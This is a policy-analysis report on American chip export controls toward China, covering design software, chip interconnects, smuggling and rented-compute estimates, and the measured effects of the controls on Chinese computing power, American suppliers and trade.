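Huawei lost access to American design software in 2019 but still designed the 7-nanometre processor in its 2023 phone, probably with programs it had bought before the cut-off. A ban on design software matters most when the buyer's foundry moves to a process newer than the buyer's software supports. China's foundries are several years behind, partly because of the controls on lithography, so the software ban has had less effect.

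Copied software is another way around a ban. An EDA program usually needs a key from a licence server before it runs, but a forged key can also work. In 2017 Synopsys sued the American company Ubiquiti, alleging that its engineers had used counterfeit keys. Nobody has a reliable count of such copies in China. A copy comes without support or up-to-date foundry data, which matters less for an old manufacturing process than for a new one.

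According to Kundojjala and colleagues, vendors track their paying customers' usage by program and by engineer, and cloud versions meter it by the hour. A vendor could cut off a cloud customer at once, but usage records don't reliably show who the customer is.

In July 2025 BIS (2025) fined Cadence $95 million for unlicensed exports of design tools and technology. Penalties in this and a parallel case totaled $140.6 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cadence settles with US government over export violation, agreeing to $140.6M penalty* (2025).

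Cadence's customer Central South CAD Center was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. BIS counted 56 violations between 2015 and 2020 in its order. Cadence's database placed the customer at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, and the Department of Justice noted that the university had a campus at 54 Deya Road. If a listed customer could keep buying for five years under an alias this easy to see through, officials have little chance of finding users who never contact the vendor.

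The foundry is a better place to check because every design has to go there to become a chip. According to Morrison Foerster, under BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a foundry's options for clearing an advanced chip depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. This check works at TSMC and Samsung, but SMIC has no reason to enforce American rules against Chinese designers.

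### Chinese design software

Chinese suppliers met more than 10% of the country's demand for EDA software in 2024, according to an estimate in TrendForce's *Chinese EDA Consolidation Falters as Empyrean Drops Xpeedic Acquisition* (2025). Leading suppliers include Empyrean, founded in 2009, and Primarius. In December 2025, Univista, a five-year-old company led by former Synopsys and Cadence staff, began preparing for a stock-market listing, according to TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025). By 2023, Huawei and other Chinese firms had built and validated tools for 14-nanometre and older processes.

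A buyer that has lost all three foreign vendors needs replacement software for every design step, and most Chinese firms cover only some of them. Empyrean's planned purchase of its rival Xpeedic might have helped to fill the gaps, but Empyrean dropped the deal in July 2025, a week after the American letters lapsed, because the two could not agree on terms. Chinese vendors have one advantage: SMIC has strong reasons to share its process data with them. They will probably replace foreign software for mature chips within a few years, but replacing it for 5-nanometre-class accelerators should take longer.

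AI could shorten that time. In September 2026 Synopsys agreed to build a chip-design model with OpenAI, and it is exploring similar partnerships with Chinese AI labs for the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). Many observers expect AI to displace some of the vendors' traditional software, and AI could help Chinese programmers write substitutes.

### Links between chips

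A large model doesn't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of nine H800 GPUs, and training needs far more space for intermediate results. Developers therefore spread the work over many GPUs, which have to exchange data constantly.

Inside a server, Nvidia's GPUs communicate over NVLink, usually through short copper connections. Servers communicate over a slower network such as InfiniBand, which Nvidia also sells. Copper works for only a couple of metres at these speeds, so longer connections use optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back.

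| Link | What it joins | Speed per GPU, each way (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 server | 8 GPUs | 450 |
| NVLink, H800 server | 8 GPUs | 200 |
| NVLink, NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs | 900 |
| InfiniBand, one 400-gigabit card | Servers in a data center | 50 |

Some ways of dividing work among GPUs need much faster links than others. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each calculation and must constantly exchange partial results. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU handles different layers of the model and passes on its results less often.

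Slow links also matter less if the GPUs keep calculating while data is in transit. Suppose each training step takes 10 milliseconds of calculation and 4 of communication. If the GPUs do one after the other, halving the link speed lengthens the step from 14 to 18 milliseconds. If they do both at once, the step takes 10 milliseconds either way.

### The bandwidth threshold and the H800

The October 2022 rule covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding memory, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A chip needed a licence only if it also exceeded a limit on processing power, so a company could escape the rule by slowing the links without changing the processor.

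Nvidia did this with the A800, introduced in late 2022, and the H800, introduced in 2023, which were versions of the A100 and H100 for China. The H800's NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes a second in both directions combined, down from 900. Its standard server connection added about 128, which kept the total below the 600 threshold. The H800 did AI calculations as fast as the H100.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap that October. BIS had concluded that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, so it replaced the bandwidth test with limits based on processing power and performance density. The old test did have the advantage of being narrower, since it had excluded Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that the new rule covered. Interconnect bandwidth became a criterion again in April 2025, as one of several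 in the letter that restricted the H20.

### What DeepSeek did with slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how its engineers worked around the chip's reduced interconnect bandwidth. They avoided tensor parallelism in training and overlapped communication with calculation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this overlap meant that most of the heavy traffic between GPUs could be "fully hidden".

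DeepSeek also changed the model to reduce traffic between servers. In V3's mixture-of-experts layers, each token uses only eight of 256 specialised parts, called experts, plus one that all tokens share. If the eight were on different servers, the GPU would have to send the token over the slow network eight times. DeepSeek put 32 experts on each server and limited each token to experts on at most four servers, so the token crosses the network at most four times. NVLink then passes it on inside each server. Sending the tokens as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halved the network traffic again.

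The workarounds used up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing groups, about 15%, for communication during training, although training on H100s would also have required some of them. They also made the code much more complicated. Nobody has published the same training run on H100s, so the overall effect of the slower links remains uncertain.

DeepSeek had unusually good engineers, and another lab might have lost more. But the number of chips seems to have limited the company more than the speed of their links. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, and Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept it to just over 2,000. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) find in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power after the 2022 controls, though they don't show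 that the controls caused the shift.

Links may be a stronger lever over how fast a finished model answers. Zhao and colleagues calculate an upper limit for V3. Each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each to nine experts. A token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take up one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a 50-gigabyte link, one exchange takes

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 billion = 121 microseconds

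The model has 61 layers, and each needs two such exchanges because the GPUs alternate between two batches. One token therefore takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which caps the speed at 67 tokens a second for each user. In an NVL72 rack, where every GPU has a 900-gigabyte-per-second link to the other 71, the cap would be about 1,200 tokens a second. Both caps are theoretical.

The H800's slower NVLink hardly affects this limit, since DeepSeek sends this traffic over InfiniBand when serving users. The valuable feature is a fast connection among many GPUs, but the 2022 rule tested only the speed of each chip.

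### Huawei's large clusters

Huawei has used interconnects to make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in one fast network. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL72 rack, although each Ascend had about a third of the computing power of one of the rack's GPUs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes preparations to run DeepSeek's models on the system.

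The NVL72 connects its GPUs with copper because they all fit in one rack. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, so it needs fibre and 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for each accelerator. It uses nearly four times as much electricity as the NVL72, but China can tolerate this because power is easier to get there than chips.

Memory is the bigger problem. At eight stacks per accelerator, Huawei's system uses 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory against Nvidia's 576, or about three times as many per unit of computing power. More links therefore help Huawei only if it can obtain the chips and memory that they connect.

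Huawei is going further in the same direction. In September 2025 it announced a system with 8,192 accelerators, due at the end of 2026. It has developed its own connection standard, Unified Bus, which Zhao and colleagues mention as a new way to combine the links inside and between servers.

### Optical transceivers

Chinese companies lead the market for the transceivers that such clusters need. The market research firm LightCounting ranked Suzhou-based Innolight first in the world for 2024, and Chinese companies took most of the other places in the top ten. Innolight earned more than 80% of its revenue that year outside mainland China, and its customers include Nvidia and Google.

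American data centers need huge numbers of transceivers. Analysts often assume two or three for each GPU, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs like the one behind GPT-6 Astra would need 200,000 to 300,000. If Beijing restricted exports, some American buyers would have to wait for Coherent and other non-Chinese makers to expand. Washington is already uneasy about this dependence. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Pentagon wanted to add Innolight and its Chinese rival Eoptolink to its list of companies that it says help China's military.

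Innolight and Eoptolink in turn depend on American suppliers. They buy many of their signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell, and some of their lasers from Lumentum and Coherent. The two transceiver makers also have factories in Thailand. Nvidia is developing switches with the optical parts built in, which would reduce its need for separate transceivers.

### Enforcement and design

Design software and interconnects compare as follows on the checklist for levers:

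| | Design software | Interconnects |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Three vendors, with one leader at most steps | Nvidia leads, but Huawei has its own system |
| Jurisdiction | US authority over all three vendors | US over Nvidia and Broadcom, China over most transceiver makers |
| What officials can observe | Paying customers, but not copies | A chip's rated speed, but not how well its owner uses it |
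| Main workaround | Old licences, copies and local programs | Better software, or more chips and fibre |
| Time to replace | A few years for mature chips, longer for advanced ones | Little time needed, as Chinese systems already exist |
| Cost of use | Lost sales and customers who move to local suppliers | Lost sales, and possible Chinese limits on transceivers |

The main problem with banning design software is enforcement. Customers could keep using installed and copied programs, so a ban would take effect slowly, over several years, as licences expired and foundries introduced new processes. The United States dropped its 2025 ban after 40 days, and Chinese customers learned from it that they needed a local alternative.

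The 2022 limit on bandwidth between chips was easy to enforce because anyone could check a chip's specifications. But bandwidth is only one of the things that make a chip useful, so Nvidia could lower it without reducing the chip's other capabilities, and DeepSeek could recover much of the loss in software. Ansari considers proposals for chips that can connect to only a few others speculative, and they would have the same weakness. A treaty that relied on such chips to prevent large training runs would have to assume that developers won't find better ways to divide the work.

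According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 limit on the computing power that a data center may provide to Chinese companies without a licence is equal to about 760 H100s, and data centers that share work over a network count as one. A cloud company therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several linked sites, whatever the speed of the links.

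## Have export controls limited China's computing power?

Export controls have probably cut China's AI computing power substantially, possibly by half, but any estimate depends on a guess about what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 10% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centers and buying from Huawei. Their best models are less than a year behind the American ones.

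### Chips, computing power and models

Officials could judge the controls by how many advanced chips reach China, by China's total computing power or by the quality of its AI models. These measures can give different results, because a company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chip may buy several weaker ones, and a company with little computing power may still produce a good model through clever engineering or by copying a rival.

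Judging the effect of export controls requires estimating what would have happened without them. Chinese companies might have bought many more Nvidia chips, but only if they had the money and Nvidia had enough chips to sell. To estimate the effect on Chinese models, analysts would also have to know how much those extra chips would have improved them. The effect is therefore easiest to estimate for chips and hardest for models, although BIS's stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models.

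### Thresholds, and chips built to pass under them

After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with their slower links, until BIS stopped those sales a year later with limits on two scores:

total processing performance = trillions of operations a second × bits per operation

performance density = total processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a processing score of about 16,000 (2,000 times 8). The 2023 rule covered any chip scoring 4,800 or more, and lower-scoring chips if their performance density was high. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under another of the rule's thresholds, 2,400.

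ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many of each chip Chinese customers bought legally. It converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's 8-bit operations per second by the H100's:

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Legal sales ended | Bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
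| H800 | about 16,000 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The last column understates the H20's usefulness. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed but gave it about 4,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate answers for users. By that measure, the H20s were equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the figure based on arithmetic speed. The 2023 thresholds therefore restricted training much more than the running of finished models.

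In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 chip to China. It relented in July, but Beijing then began restricting imports of the chip.

A larger change came on 8 December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes the decision partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a real competitor to Nvidia. Under the January 2026 policy, officials consider chips with a processing score below 21,000 case by case. This makes the H200, which scores about 16,000, eligible and excludes Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled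 and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Few H200s have reached Chinese data centers, mostly because Beijing has not cleared them. In May 2026, American officials approved sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled while the buyers waited for Chinese clearance, according to Forkast. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several big internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each.

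### Smuggling

The largest smuggling case so far concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department accuses them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which allegedly sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025. Bloomberg has also reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear whether the remaining GPUs, roughly 50,000, are in China.

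Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations for 2024 and 2025 and gets almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may never have arrived, and investigators surely missed others, so Epoch AI adjusts for both:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that arrived / share of smuggling detected

Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The total smuggled would be about 190,000 if investigators detected 80% of smuggling, 600,000 if they detected 25%, and 1.5 million if they detected 10%. Epoch AI's own range from this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is almost the same, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Nobody knows that rate for chips. Epoch AI chose its middle value of about 25% partly by looking at how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected.

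A separate estimate starts with the sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Reporters found 70 to 100 distributors in 2024, one of whom described an order for 2,000 chips. The estimate multiplies the likely number of sellers by their likely yearly sales and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass them, which gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

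ChinaTalk's estimate is 452,000, well inside Epoch AI's range. Both estimates build on a model that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published for 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Customs records can point to smuggling that was never caught. Juniewicz (2026), in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 100,000 GPUs. Some of the difference could come from legal trade through third countries, because importers usually record where goods were made and exporters usually record where they were sent.

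Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Two days before the hearing, House investigators had questioned him for more than 11 hours about Nvidia's business dealings and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

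### Rented data centers

Chinese companies can also rent time on Nvidia's best chips in other countries instead of importing them. This was generally legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about a million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than they got from any other source. The largest part is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

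This is the least reliable part of ChinaTalk's count. The analyst added up known clusters, guessed the size of those without published figures and multiplied the total to allow for unreported clusters. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would say. The upper limit on what those customers could rent is too high to help much. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the world's commercially rentable stock at about 9 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting chips that Chinese customers couldn't have used.

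The delay in sending data abroad does not seem to prevent Chinese labs from training large models on rented chips, though ChinaTalk suspects it does. As a reader pointed out in reply, the heavy traffic during training runs between chips in the same data center, and the user in Beijing only has to send the training data once and collect the finished model. The reader thinks China's own restrictions on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle.

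BIS tried to close this route with its rule on remote computing, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centers that already give Chinese companies more than the limit of about 760 H100s have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions. Officials will review applications case by case.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement if they report their shipments, but still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

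The rule exempts recommender systems, the programs that choose what a social media user or online shopper sees next, because BIS considers them no comparable security threat. This leaves a gap because the same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption works only if the data center's owner checks what the customer runs. The legal position of earlier deals is also unsettled. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about them contestable and notes that the public can comment until 19 January.

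The November rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

### Huawei's chips and the TSMC front company

Some of the chips described as Chinese-made came from Taiwan. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a processor made by TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. The design matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese company that was apparently ordering on Huawei's behalf. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the United States put the company on the Entity List in January 2025. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million of these processors.

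Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of the processors that TSMC made in breach of American rules, so three million would be enough for up to 1.5 million accelerators. ChinaTalk puts domestic chips at 904,000 H100-equivalents, of which the 910C accounts for about 500,000. More than half of China's home-grown computing power may therefore contain these TSMC processors, and much of its memory came from South Korea. This part of the total is weak evidence of what China can make by itself.

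Production in 2026 is a better guide, because Huawei is running out of the foreign parts. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates output by working out how many accelerators each source of memory could support:

| Huawei chip | Memory source | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary Chinese memory, slower than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
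| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million units, nearly double the 800,000 in 2025. A Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's own expectations gives the same total. The mix is less certain because it depends on guesses about how much memory Huawei had left.

Huawei designed the new chips to compensate for the low yields of SMIC, which makes their processors. Each chip has two processors of about 400 square millimetres, compared with two of 665 in the 910C. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the rate implied by SMIC's reported yields, the smaller size raises the share of processors that work from about 39% to 57%. But it also limits the chips' speed. The 950DT, Huawei's most powerful chip, does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

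Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of only 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6% at the extremes of the estimates. The Hudson Institute cites figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict controls, that put Huawei at 1 to 2% of American output.

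Chip counts give a very different impression. Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware. These figures help in judging who is winning customers in China, but they count weak and strong chips equally.

### How large is the gap?

Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power range from 5% to about 14%, largely because analysts define "Chinese" computing power differently. A chip that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, for example, could count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership or Chinese by use.

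| Estimate | What it counts | Method | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Company sales and disclosures to the end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, imports | Chips located in China | Customs records and Chinese production since 2022 | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China plus rented ones | Adding up each source | About 14% |

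Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world total. Adding them to the ownership figure gives about 8%, close to the customs estimate. The customs method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. In the same data, China has 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, and the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

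ChinaTalk estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models also got about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk claims only to be right within an order of magnitude. According to a Chinese government speech, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

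Other recent comparisons put American computing power at seven to ten times China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one. The gap between the largest sites is wider. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Chinese data centers are harder to find, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on them as lower bounds.

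The controls may have reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies by about 30%. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had historically accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-center revenue. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of these, they would have 4 million, more than twice the 1.8 million now in China. Counting the million they rent abroad, they have 2.8 million, about 30% less than they would have had.

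If Chinese companies would have bought only a tenth without the controls, they would have 2 million, and the controls would have had almost no effect. They do have less to spend than American companies. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings. But the controls caused some of that difference, since a company that cannot buy good chips has less reason to build data centers. A fifth seems closer to the truth than a tenth, given what Chinese companies were buying before 2022 and how much they have paid smugglers since.

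Chips were also scarce, and CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of computing power in 2026. In a shortage, a chip withheld from a Chinese company usually goes to another customer, often an American cloud company. This widens the gap by adding to American computing power as well as limiting China's.

### The lag of Chinese models

Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can test them against American ones. Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). The gap has narrowed enough that Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes American policy as at a crossroads.

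A lead of six to nine months looks small beside a sevenfold lead in computing power. Suppose the computing power behind the largest models grows fivefold a year. A developer with a seventh of the leader's computing power would then need about 14 months to reach the same scale. Chinese labs are closer than that, for reasons that have little to do with whether the controls work:

- They may put more of their computing power into one project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that even Google has only about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, and that what counts is how much goes into a single effort.
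- They learn from American models, both from published research and by training on the models' answers. Anthropic wants Washington to stop the second practice, though as a competitor it would benefit.
- They rent or smuggle the chips they are not supposed to have.

The lag could also overstate the effect of the controls, because Chinese labs have less money and would probably trail somewhat even without the controls. A six-month lag is possible whether the controls did nothing or stopped China from taking the lead.

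Of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. This suggests that Chinese developers still considered Nvidia's chips worth the difficulty of obtaining them, legally or illegally.

### Did the controls work?

Defenders of the controls can point to Huawei's low output and to signs of unmet demand in China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and, even if it made four million chips that year, 2% in 2027. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of shortages. Smuggled chips sell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would have little reason to pay if Chinese chips were as good or if foreign chips were easy to buy legally.

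Critics reply that the United States let China buy nearly everything it needed for three years. The H800 was barely weaker than the H100, the H20 was better than the H100 for running models, and renting chips abroad remained legal until November 2026. Meanwhile, Chinese models kept getting closer to American ones, and Huawei gained customers. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

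Much of the critics' evidence concerns badly designed or late controls, which supports tightening controls as much as abandoning them. Their stronger argument is that the controls created a market for Huawei. The Institute for Progress answers that Beijing would have protected Huawei's market anyway, and that Huawei cannot make enough chips to fill it. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports the first claim. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says some policymakers feel misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back its industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026).

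There is good evidence that the controls reduced the number of advanced chips in China, and fairly good evidence that they reduced its total computing power. Nobody has shown how much they weakened its models. The outcome now depends on Beijing as well as Washington. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would provide more computing power than all that Chinese companies had bought legally from foreign suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. If Beijing lets them in, the computing power ChinaTalk counted inside China will grow by a third.

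## What have the controls done to companies, trade and innovation?

American suppliers lost sales and market value when Washington restricted exports to their Chinese customers, and the restricted Chinese companies shrank. Many Chinese firms did more research afterwards. It is harder to tell how much of that research the controls caused, because Beijing was already paying for it.

Most studies of these effects use difference-in-differences, which compares how much the firms affected by a control changed after it was introduced with how much similar firms changed over the same period. The difference is the estimated effect of the control. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the control.

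### American suppliers

The main study of American firms is *Securing Technological Leadership?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) followed companies whose Chinese customers were added to one of three American restriction lists, chiefly the Entity List. They identified these suppliers in the FactSet database and compared them with American firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to China but not to anyone on the lists.

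| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change after the listing |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 trading days | −2.5%, or $857 million for the average supplier |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| New Chinese customers | −60 to −68% |
| American customers | No significant change |

The share-price losses total about $130 billion across 156 suppliers. Banks also cut term loans to the affected companies, charged them more interest and gave them less time to repay.

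Suppliers also dropped unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75% more often than before, relative to the comparison group. An American exporter can be liable if its customer passes the goods on to a restricted firm, so many apparently decided that unlisted Chinese buyers weren't worth the risk. The suppliers did not make up for these lost customers in allied countries in the three years after a listing.

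The company accounts end in 2022, so the losses mostly reflect cases such as Huawei's and are little evidence of the effects of that October's chip rules. The economists also counted customers, not sales, so their count would not change if an accelerator designer sold ten times as much to the same American cloud companies. They left out 17 of the 156 suppliers because the market had reacted more strongly to a later listing of the same customer than to the first. This probably makes the average revenue loss look somewhat larger, although they report similar, noisier results with those suppliers included.

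More American firms now face such losses. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

### Research spending

Andreas Schumacher reached a more reassuring result in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He used managers' remarks to investors to decide which of the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index the controls had affected. Then he compared research spending in the two years before and after each control.

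After the 2019 Huawei listing, affected and unaffected companies both raised their research spending about 30%. Patent filings rose 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 rules, research spending rose 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others. Patents for that period were not yet public.

A simple difference-in-differences calculation would give an implausibly large estimate, that the 2022 controls raised research spending by 41 percentage points. The controls affected companies that sell AI chips and the tools to make them, and the AI boom began within weeks. Schumacher names the boom as a likely explanation. Without the controls, these companies might have raised their spending even more.

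Schumacher also used the index as it stood in September 2024, two years after the rules, so companies that the controls had badly hurt might already have dropped out of it. His comparison still shows that the controls caused no collapse in research. It doesn't contradict the New York Fed's results, because he did not study revenue and the Fed economists found that suppliers cut staff but not investment.

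*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a research poster, uses a difference-in-differences analysis and finds that innovation and financial performance declined at American suppliers after the US added their Chinese customers to the Entity List. The American suppliers' shares fell by 2.93%, close to the New York Fed's figure, while shares of the customers' Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48%.

Estimates of larger losses usually come from simulations. In *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Long (2025) calculates that American firms could lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year after a complete break with China. South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion of that, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms $9 billion. No government has imposed such a break, and most of the gains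 would go to companies in allied countries, which would not get them if their governments joined the ban.

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, which defends the controls in a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, grants that they cost American firms sales but treats those losses as the wrong measure. It argues that the real danger is foreign competitors undercutting the controls, so that China reaches the frontier anyway and American firms lose their position as well as their revenue.

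### Trade

Foreign toolmakers seem to have filled the gap at first. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, compares exports covered by four rounds of American controls with exports of other products or to other destinations. It uses monthly data on 32 product categories from January 2017 to August 2024.

| Exports to China | Effect of the American controls |
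|---|---|
| American chips | −21% |
| American chipmaking equipment | No significant change |
| Equipment from other countries | +66%, or about $11.5 billion a year |
| Equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Equipment from Japan | +65% |

Taiwan was the only other exporter whose sales of both chips and equipment to China fell, which fits its close ties to American chip companies. The increase in equipment exports took about eight months to appear and then lasted for the rest of the period.

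American companies probably made some of these "foreign" machines in factories abroad. Customs data show where a machine ships from, not who owns the factory, and Singapore is among the countries whose equipment exports rose. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen compared the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China with equipment exports from the United States to China. For every dollar of those exports, the companies sold $1.10 worth of equipment in China in 2016 and $3.10 worth in 2024.

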